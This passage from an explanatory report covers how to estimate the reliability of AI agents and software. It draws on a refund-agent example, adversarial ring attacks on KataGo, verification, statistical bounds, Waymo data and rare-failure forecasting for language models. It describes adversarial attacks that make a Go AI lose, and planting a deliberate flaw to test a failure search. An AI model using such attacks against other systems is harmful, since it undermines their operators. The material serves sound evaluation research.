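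| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so these figures don't measure whether KataGo became more or less robust between versions. They show only that an attacker could still beat each version regularly.

Most of the successful attacks used rings again, but of a different size or with different stones inside. Humans find the variants about equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned about one didn't carry over well to the next. One new kind of attack got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. It became less effective when KataGo searched for longer.

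The defences did make attacks harder. A new attacker trained against the program produced by the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where its progress had stalled. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computing power. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

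A later defence looks better but hasn't faced an equally hard test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The network reduced what the paper calls the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. It also played ordinary Go better, so improving robustness doesn't always reduce average performance. But the researchers measured the attack probability on 24 games supplied by the original attack's researchers. Earlier versions resisted a fixed attack and then easily lost to a retrained one, so this result doesn't show how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

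By August 2026, KataGo had released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a post by a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. No one seems to have published an attempt to train an attacker against these networks. The ring attack on the earlier transformer is a reason to doubt that the new design alone is enough to stop such attacks, although the new networks may also have learned from many more ring positions.

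### What a failed search for failures shows

A successful attack puts an upper limit on worst-case reliability, because the worst context is at least as bad as the one the attacker found. An unsuccessful attack shows only that one search method, with a certain budget, didn't find a failure, so it doesn't set a lower limit.

KataGo shows how weak that evidence can be. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. The final attacker in the nine rounds of attack and defence beat every version, including three intermediate ones that had seemed fairly robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly. The researchers concluded that those earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that the three versions were no more robust than the last one.

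Random testing is especially poor at finding rare failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. A typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so it would take over 300,000 random test episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than training took.

Their alternative uses the agent's own history. Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, so the researchers used data from training to fit a network that predicts which starting positions lead to falls. They then drew many starting positions at random, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. In the median case, this took 33 episodes. For a simulated racing car, it took 5 episodes to find a crash, compared with 1,000 for random testing. (How to turn such results into a failure probability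 is the subject of "Estimating failures too rare to observe".)

The method relies on the final agent failing in similar ways to the earlier ones, so it could miss a new kind of failure. This risk showed up in a simpler search the researchers tried, which reran the starting positions that had caused falls during training. For one humanoid agent, the search found no failures, although the agent still fell from other positions.

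A search that finds no failures is better evidence of reliability if the same method finds failures in similar agents known to have them. The shop could test its search on a copy of the agent with a deliberate flaw, such as an instruction to approve any claim that mentions a particular holiday. If the search misses that flaw, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. The evidence is also better if several different methods find nothing, and if they have a larger budget than a real attacker would. Even then, the shop should report what it tried and for how long, and not say that the agent has no such failures.

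### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a set, which a search can't do. One simple method takes a range for each input and calculates bounds on each neuron's output. Suppose a neuron outputs 2x − y, or zero if that is negative, where x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2x is between 0.8 and 1.2, so the output is between 0.5 and 1.1. The calculation covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. If the bounds on the whole network's output are on the acceptable side of a threshold, no input in the set can make the output cross it.

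The ranges tend to become too wide in larger networks. If two neurons both output x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it does not account for the fact that both outputs come from the same input. The proof may then fail even though the network is safe.

An exact method avoids this by considering whether each neuron outputs zero or passes its number on. Once that is fixed for every neuron, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved several properties of experimental networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 neurons of this kind. That allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations, but their software ruled out most of them without checking each one. Newer tools can handle much larger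 networks, mostly for small ranges of inputs.

Such proofs aren't feasible for a language-model agent. Its network has billions of adjustable numbers, and the ranges would become too wide to be useful long before the last layer. The standard is also hard to express. Engineers can write "advise a turn when another aircraft is this close" as a condition on a few numbers, but nobody has a formula for whether a customer deserves a refund. And a proof about the network wouldn't cover the whole agent, whose results also depend on its tools, its records and what customers write next.

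The shop can, however, prove things about the ordinary software around the agent. If the payment system rejects refunds above $100 and stops after 50 a day, and the agent has no other way to pay, it can't pay out more than $5,000 a day, whatever the model does. Similarly, the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early removed one kind of loss completely, whereas training on ring positions only made the other kind less frequent. A payment limit caps the damage even from failures that no test has found, but it doesn't make the agent's decisions more reliable.

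## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Nobody can yet prove that a refund agent is reliable, so the shop has to test it. The number of test requests needed depends mainly on how low a failure rate the shop wants to claim.

Suppose it wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 episodes. The calculation is the one that gave 59 clean episodes for a 5% limit. An agent with failure probability p completes n independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at p = 0.001 this must be no more than 5%:

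0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

This takes 2,995 episodes with no failures. For any small p the answer is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. A claim of one failure in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 clean episodes. Raising the confidence in the original claim from 95% to 99% adds far fewer, for a total of about 4,600. A shop that receives 50 refund requests a day would need two months to collect 2,995 of them, and somebody has to work out the right answer to each.

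### When some episodes fail

The shop can still make its claim after a failure if it runs more episodes. The exact upper confidence bound, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, works for any number of failures. If k of n episodes fail, the 95% bound is the value of p that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer failures. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time. With no failures, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the zero-failure rule. A spreadsheet can calculate the bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

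The table shows how many episodes the one-in-1,000 claim needs if the shop allows some failures. The last column gives the chance that a good agent, with a true failure rate of one in 5,000, passes the test.

| Failures allowed | Episodes needed | Chance that the good agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 75% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 87% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 93% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 98% |

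The shortest test rejects this agent almost half the time, so a team that expects its agent to be good may prefer a longer one. The team has to choose the length before testing starts. If it plans for 2,995 episodes, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,740, an agent exactly at the limit gets another opportunity to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Many textbooks teach a simpler bound based on the normal distribution. With an observed failure rate p̂ = k/n, it is p̂ + 1.645 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This works well when there are many failures, but when there are none the bound is zero, however short the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a failure, so the normal bound would be too low at least 37% of the time instead of 5%. If the agent fails once in 1,000 episodes, the normal bound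 is 0.26% and the exact one is 0.47%. The normal curve fits poorly here because it is symmetric, whereas the number of failures can't go below zero and has a long tail on the high side.

### Repeated runs of the same task

All these figures assume independent episodes. Suppose the shop has only 100 past requests and runs the agent 50 times on each. It has 5,000 results, but if the agent misreads a request once, it will probably misread it again.

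The correlation within a task, ρ, measures how strongly one run predicts another run of the same task. It is 1 for agent A in the earlier comparison and 0 for agent B. With N tasks and m runs of each, the results give as precise an estimate of the average success rate as this number of independent episodes:

effective sample size = Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 100 tasks, 50 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 5,000/25.5, or about 196 independent episodes. Most of the runs add little, since five per task would already be equivalent to about 167 independent episodes, and no number of runs on the same tasks could be equivalent to more than 200. The shop would learn more from 100 new requests than from another 5,000 runs of the old ones.

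The difference matters most when no run fails. If all 5,000 runs succeed, treating them as independent gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 0.06%, while treating them as 196 episodes gives 1.5%. But you can't estimate the correlation from results with no failures. If the agent's failures come from a few kinds of request that it always gets wrong, such as gift cards, the correlation is close to 1 and the safe figure is 3%, the bound for 100 episodes without a failure.

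Different tasks can be correlated too, as when many customers complain about the same faulty product in the same week. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, note that software failures close together in time usually depend on each other. They therefore count a longer stretch of use, such as a whole flight, as one trial, because separate flights are more plausibly independent. The shop could similarly count all requests about one incident as one trial.

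### What a clean record predicts

The shop may also want to know how long a clean record is likely to last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for software that runs continuously, such as flight controls. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so that the software survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). Their observer has no prior belief about the rate, which they represent by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, high rates are much less plausible than low ones. Averaging the survival probability over all the rates, weighted by how plausible they now are, gives

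P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the odds of surviving another 1,000 are even, and the chance of surviving another 10,000 is 9%. The result for separate episodes is almost the same. If every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first, the chance that n clean episodes will be followed by m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After the shop's 2,995 clean refunds, the odds that the next 2,995 will also be clean are therefore roughly even. This is consistent with the 95% bound of one in 1,000, because even a much lower failure rate of one in 4,000 makes a failure in that many refunds slightly more likely than not.

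Aviation rules demand far more than this. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for airliners. They point out that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But an observer with no prior belief would need to see a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, to have even odds that the next billion would also be failure-free.

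Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that their flat prior is unrealistic, because nobody starts from complete ignorance. So they also calculate what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the software has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one example, the observer must give it a 46% chance before the test. The test raises that to 50%, so almost all of the final confidence comes from the observer's prior belief.

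### Why debugging gives diminishing returns

Developers don't usually leave a failure alone. They fix its cause and test again, and the software improves. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system, for which a statistical model estimated the mean time to the next failure as testing went on. These are some of their results, in units of execution time:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
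|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 71 |

Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

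Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, extended such trends to the level of reliability that aircraft need. The two NASA researchers took six experimental programs whose failure rates fell steadily as programmers removed bugs, and assumed that the trend would continue. Just waiting for the last bug that had to be removed to cause a failure would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

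Fixes can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. This seems a bigger problem for learned agents, because retraining a network can change how it handles any request, including ones it used to get right, whereas a programmer can often show that a corrected line affects only a few functions. A shop that retrains its agent after a failure should therefore treat it as a new agent and start counting again.

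### Evidence from outside the tests

Since testing alone can't support very strong claims, Littlewood and Strigini examined whether other evidence could make up the difference.

A good development process is one possible source of evidence that software is reliable. Suppose a company's method has produced sufficiently reliable software n times out of n. With no prior belief about the method, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five successes. Even this may be optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has checked that the earlier products were reliable. A company building its first refund agent has even less evidence of this kind.

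Redundancy works well for hardware, where designers can often assume that separate parts fail independently, but that assumption can be wrong for software. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three programs vote, each fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

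The shop would have the same problem if it let three language models vote on each refund. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 0.03% of the time. But if 0.5% of requests mislead all three, the majority is wrong at least that often. Voting still helps, but the shop has to measure how much by testing the whole system. For very reliable systems, Butler and Finelli show that such testing is infeasible. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing probably won't reveal it, even if that is a thousand times as often as they would fail together if their failures were independent.

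Littlewood and Strigini saw more promise in mathematical proof, but they noted that a proof may contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problems.

A good process record gives the observer more initial confidence, and a clean test adds to it, but Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining all this evidence doesn't make the case dramatically stronger. They also advise designing the wider system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time, for example, never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The shop does something similar when it caps the refunds its agent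 can pay.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review about twenty years on, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that their paper set no fixed limit on how reliable software can be shown to be, though readers have often thought it set one, such as one failure in 10,000. They say that what is feasible depends on the system and on how much evidence its developer can collect, but maintain that some requirements are still out of reach. For example, the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B, a British reactor licensed in the early 1990s.

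### Whether software has a failure rate at all

Some engineers reject this reasoning. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the probability of success isn't the same each time a program runs. A program with a 16-bit counter could work 65,535 times and then be certain to fail on the next run. A program that mishandles leap years could start in March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and fail on 29 February 2020. Standards also disagree. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, includes a table of clean runs based on the arithmetic above, while DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, says that current methods for predicting failure rates aren't trustworthy enough.

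We think the leap-year example is a good reason to limit a claim to the conditions of the test, and the counter a good reason to test an agent that has been running for months as well as a fresh one, since an agent that keeps notes from one customer to the next could easily go wrong in the same way. But abandoning numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini reply to such critics that even choosing between two sets of development practices depends on which one makes accidents rarer, which is a question about probabilities.

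Daniels and Tudor also write that the models require a test without any failures, and that a single failure means starting again. The Clopper–Pearson bound shows that neither is necessary if the developer doesn't change the software.

### How doubt limits a claim

Sizewell B's software-based protection system was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Nuclear experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the plant's safety case then found that one failure in 1,000 demands was acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Regulators accepted that figure, and later tests supported it. At one stage, the reasoning seems to have been that if experts were fairly confident in one in 10,000, they could treat one in 1,000 as certain.

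Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, examined whether that step is legitimate. Suppose an expert is willing to say only that the failure probability is at most y, with doubt x, meaning a probability x that it is higher. The worst case consistent with this statement is that the failure probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The probability that the next demand fails is then

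(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

The result can't be lower than the doubt x, however small y is. To treat one in 1,000 as a safe figure for the chance of failure, the experts would have needed to be 99.91% confident that the failure rate was at most one in 10,000. If the shop's manager is 95% sure that the refund agent fails at most once in 1,000 episodes and knows nothing more about its failure rate, the chance of failure on the next refund could be as high as 5.1%.

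Fresh tests help a great deal, because an agent that always fails can't pass even one. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. The worst-case failure probability falls from 1.05% before testing to 0.057% after 50 demands without a failure. The shop can use the same calculation, as long as the manager's initial confidence wasn't based on those 50 runs.

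More clean runs bring the worst case closer to y but never below it, because the expert has not ruled out a failure probability of exactly y. The worst case can fall below y if the expert also gives some chance that the system is perfect. Bertolino and Strigini explain why this matters over a long service life. A critical system in a million cars might make three billion trips in ten years. Even with a failure probability of one in a billion per trip, the chance of no failures is just 5%. But if there is a 90% chance that the system has no dangerous faults, the chance of no dangerous failures is at least 90% over any number of trips.

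They think claims of perfection are plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. The code that blocks payments above $100 is this kind of program, unlike the language model that judges refund claims. The shop can therefore reasonably be much more confident in its payment limit than any feasible number of test refunds could make it in the agent.

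### How far a car must drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, applies these statistics to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

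Harder questions require far more driving. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that they are safer at all.

Kalra and Paddock used the normal approximation for those two figures, which is reasonable because each involves nearly 100 deaths. The approximation becomes inaccurate for much safer cars. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, their formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than a fleet with no deaths would need. The exact calculation gives about 580 million. That is far below 11 billion, so a large improvement in safety takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a small one.

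Driverless fleets have now covered enough miles to test some of this. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Crashes that caused any injury were 82% less frequent. Crashes that caused a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent, a reduction of 55, which implies about three crashes instead of 58.

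Chance alone can't explain such a large gap, even though three is a small number. A 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be a reduction of 85%. The company calculated these figures itself, but from crash reports it must file with the federal safety regulator. A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered the first 56.7 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

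The results for single cities and crash types are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

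The fleet data are not yet enough to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths. Even with no deaths, the fleet's record would therefore have fallen just short of supporting the 95% claim, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo's cars because it includes freeway driving, which Waymo excludes from its own comparison with human drivers.

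Another weakness of the human figures is that people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo corrects for this only in the figure for all injuries, using a national estimate that may not suit its cities. Leaving the figures for more severe outcomes uncorrected probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's software has presumably changed over the years too, so the total covers a series of versions and gives less evidence about the newest one.

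### What cheap simulation can't provide

If real miles and refunds are slow to collect, a developer can simulate them. Butler and Finelli accept that this solves the problem for some systems. If software makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach aviation's standard in 16 days. The shop's agent is closer to this case than to a flight computer, since many copies can run at once and process thousands of practice refunds a day.

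By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but argued that the main source of doubt then becomes the test equipment and the method of marking the results. Suppose the shop uses another language model to grade its agent, and the grader misses half of the failures. A run of 2,995 passes then supports a limit of one failure in 500 instead of one in 1,000. If the grader and the agent get the same refund rule wrong, the grader will pass the agent's mistakes however many tests the shop runs.

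The formula from Bishop and colleagues shows how little the extra runs can be worth. A million clean simulated refunds give a 95% bound of about three in a million. But if there is a 1% chance that the simulation is so unrealistic that the agent would fail on real customers, the shop can't safely claim a failure probability below 1%. More simulated runs won't reduce that 1%, because they all come from the simulation in doubt. A much smaller number of real refunds, checked by a person, would. ("When test results do not carry over to use" covers the ways in which tests can be unrepresentative.)

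Simulated episodes may also be less varied than their number suggests. If a program generates 100,000 conversations from 100 scripts, the shop is testing the same 100 tasks many times, and at a correlation of 0.5 the conversations give no more information than 200 independent episodes. Simulation is more useful when testers direct it at the failures they are looking for. Some sampling methods can do this and still give a valid failure probability with far fewer trials, as "Estimating failures too rare to observe" explains.

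## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Suppose the shop's refund agent makes a disastrous payment once in 100,000 requests. If the shop tests it on n random requests, it should expect np failures, where p is the failure probability, and the standard error of its estimate of p will be about 1/√(np) of the true value. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or ten million requests. Under the zero-failure rule, 300,000 requests without a failure would be enough to put an upper limit of one in 100,000 on the rate, but the shop has far fewer than that. Replaying realistic customer traffic, covered in the next section, has the same problem.

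An evaluator can use fewer episodes by testing mostly where failures are likely and correcting the estimate for that choice, or by measuring how close the agent comes to failing and extrapolating. Both approaches depend on assumptions about failures that nobody has seen.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws test contexts from a different distribution from the operational profile, then weights the results to undo the difference. If context x has probability u(x) in use and probability q(x) in the tests, each failure in that context counts as u(x)/q(x) of a failure. With cᵢ equal to 1 if episode i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n episodes is

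p̂ = (1/n) Σ cᵢ u(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose gift cards make up 1% of the shop's real requests, and the shop makes them half of its 1,000 tests.

| Request | Share in use | Share of tests | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift card | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 50 of 500 | 1.00 |
| Other | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1 of 500 | 1.98 |

The agent failed in 5.1% of the tests, but the weighted estimate of its failure rate is 2.98/1,000, or about 0.3%. Two thirds of that comes from the single failure on an ordinary request, so the estimate is still imprecise. Importance sampling helps most when nearly all the failures occur in contexts that the evaluator tests more often.

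In the best case, the agent fails only on gift-card requests. If these make up 1% of all requests and the agent fails on one in 1,000 of them, its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. The shop can then test only gift-card requests and count each failure as 0.01. It will see 100 failures in about 100,000 episodes instead of ten million, and its estimate will be just as precise.

However, the estimate will be badly wrong if the shop has missed a region. Suppose the agent also fails on certain forged invoices, and these failures occur in 10 of every 100,000 requests. The true failure rate is 11 in 100,000, but the shop still estimates 1 in 100,000. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in 100,000, does not reflect this error because the shop calculates it entirely from gift-card requests.

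The weighted estimate is correct on average only if the tests can reach every context in which the agent might fail. The shop could ensure this by drawing 10,000 of its 100,000 test requests from the ordinary profile. Those 10,000 would include one forged-invoice failure on average, and each such failure would count as 10, raising the estimate by 10 in 100,000. But there is a 37% chance that they would include none, in which case the shop would report about one in 100,000, as before.

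### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

To use importance sampling, an evaluator has to know roughly where the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues adapted the method to trained agents by learning this from the agent's training history. They used that history because testing their finished humanoid for as long as it had trained would have produced only about three falls, too few to learn a pattern from.

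They therefore used the predictor described earlier, a network trained on records of weaker versions of the agent. It takes into account the starting position, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. They left out records from the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often.

Guiding the search with this predictor cut the median number of episodes needed to find a fall from 110,000 to 33. The guided search was fairly consistent across five agents of each kind, needing 19 to 56 episodes for the humanoids and 3 to 11 for the simulated racing cars. In the median case, random testing would take 77 hours to find a fall, while the guided search would take 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

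Finding a failure quickly doesn't show how common failures are. To estimate that, the researchers used the predicted failure probability f(x) as follows:

1. Draw a starting condition x at random from the ordinary distribution.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent from each starting condition kept, and count any failure as 1/√f(x).
4. Average these counts over the episodes, and multiply by the average of √f(x) over many ordinary starting conditions.

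Only the third step is expensive, because the others don't run the agent.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the square root gives the most precise estimate when f is the true failure probability. A starting position that is 100 times as risky as another gets only 10 times as much extra testing. Sampling in proportion to the risk itself would find failures sooner. But by the same mathematics, if every position has some chance of failure, the estimate would be no more precise than one from random testing, because the occasional failure from a safe position would have an enormous weight.

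The predictor only has to get the relative risks right. If it overestimates the risk of every position tenfold, the error cancels in the last step. This is useful because a predictor trained on weaker agents will typically overestimate how often the final agent fails.

The researchers compared how many episodes each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate, with 95% confidence:

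| | Guided estimate | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 750 | 11,000 |
| Humanoid | 15,000 | 510,000 |

A factor of three is a much looser standard than 10%, and random testing can meet it after enough episodes to expect about five failures. For the humanoid, even this looser standard required more episodes than training the agent did.

They also used the method to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen with the guided method was over three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing. The failure rate rose and fell during training, so the final version was not the most reliable.

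### If the final agent fails differently

The estimate, like the search, can miss a new kind of failure. If late training makes the agent fall from positions that used to be safe, the tests will rarely include those positions and the estimate will usually be too low.

To avoid overlooking failures, Uesato and colleagues had their humanoid predictor assign higher failure probabilities to positions unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests in parallel and using those results if they include at least several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They argue that their estimates would have varied wildly between repetitions if the predictor had missed an important group of failures. They also checked the estimates against 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes.

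This is good evidence for those two simulators. But nobody could run the same check on an agent that fails once in a billion episodes, the case where the method would be most valuable. The shop also has no training history if it buys its language model from a supplier. It could find requests that make a cheaper model fail and test its own agent on them, but it would first need evidence that the two models fail on similar requests.

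### Approaching a severe failure in steps

Some failures come in degrees. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this to break a small probability into larger ones that are easier to estimate.

Suppose the shop wants to know how often its agent overpays by more than $500. It starts with random requests and finds the overpayment that a tenth of them exceed, say $5. It then makes small changes to the requests that led to overpayments above $5, keeps only the new requests that also exceed $5, and finds the overpayment that a tenth of this second group exceed, say $50. If it generates a third group above $50 in the same way, and a tenth of that group exceed $500, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. A few hundred requests per step are enough to estimate each factor roughly. The rule for changing requests has to preserve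 their relative probabilities, or the product will be wrong.

Eshra and colleagues applied this to language models that produce extremely long or repetitive replies, which waste computing power. They tested ten models whose internals are public and, for long replies only, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method needs only a model's replies, so it also works on closed models. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution based on another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model. They therefore say the probabilities are for comparing models under common conditions and don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

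The steps can miss a severe failure that has nothing in common with the milder ones. An agent might overpay by $5 because it rounds badly and by $5,000 because it misreads a currency. Studying the small errors then won't lead to the large one. The method also needs a graded score. Uesato and colleagues rejected it for their agents because their tests recorded only whether the agent had failed.

### Forecasting from near misses

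A language model can give different replies to the same request, so a request that produced a good reply in testing may still have a 1% chance of producing a bad one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose models they tested.

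In one method, researchers first estimate the probability p that a reply to each test query shows the unwanted behaviour, then convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in nearly a straight line at high scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the highest score among many more queries.

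For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests typically has a 0.01% chance of failure and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. In powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², so the exponent has halved. On a straight line, it halves again with every further tenfold increase:

| Number of requests | Highest failure chance among them | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
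| 10,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 32% | Forecast |

A shop that ran each of the 1,000 requests once would probably see no failures. With the forecast, it would expect some requests among the next 100,000 to fail about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues validated the method with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each query, they measured the probability that a model would produce a particular harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual figure 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. This difference matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

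The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. The simpler method's average error was a factor of about 250. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute errors were below two percentage points.

The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which can be high even if each query is fairly safe. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by an average factor of about 20.

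Any one sentence represents the full range of harmful replies poorly. In a smaller test, the researchers therefore generated at least 100 full replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. Three quarters of the time, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's failure probability would exceed 50%. All these tests assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and none extrapolates by more than a factor of 1,000.

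### Where the forecasts fall short

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested 11 models from two families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the worst of these sizes, the actual highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

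These factors come from only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, and the researchers picked the least favourable deployment size for each model. With larger test sets, the error could change direction. In a separate analysis of one of the smaller models, again with offensive first words and ten times as many deployment prompts as test prompts, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. These results show that the error can be large and its direction hard to predict.

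Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three parts. The first is chance, because the ten highest scores vary from one test set to another. The second is curvature, because the true tail may bend away from the fitted line in either direction. The third arises when the test set lacks some rare, risky kind of input.

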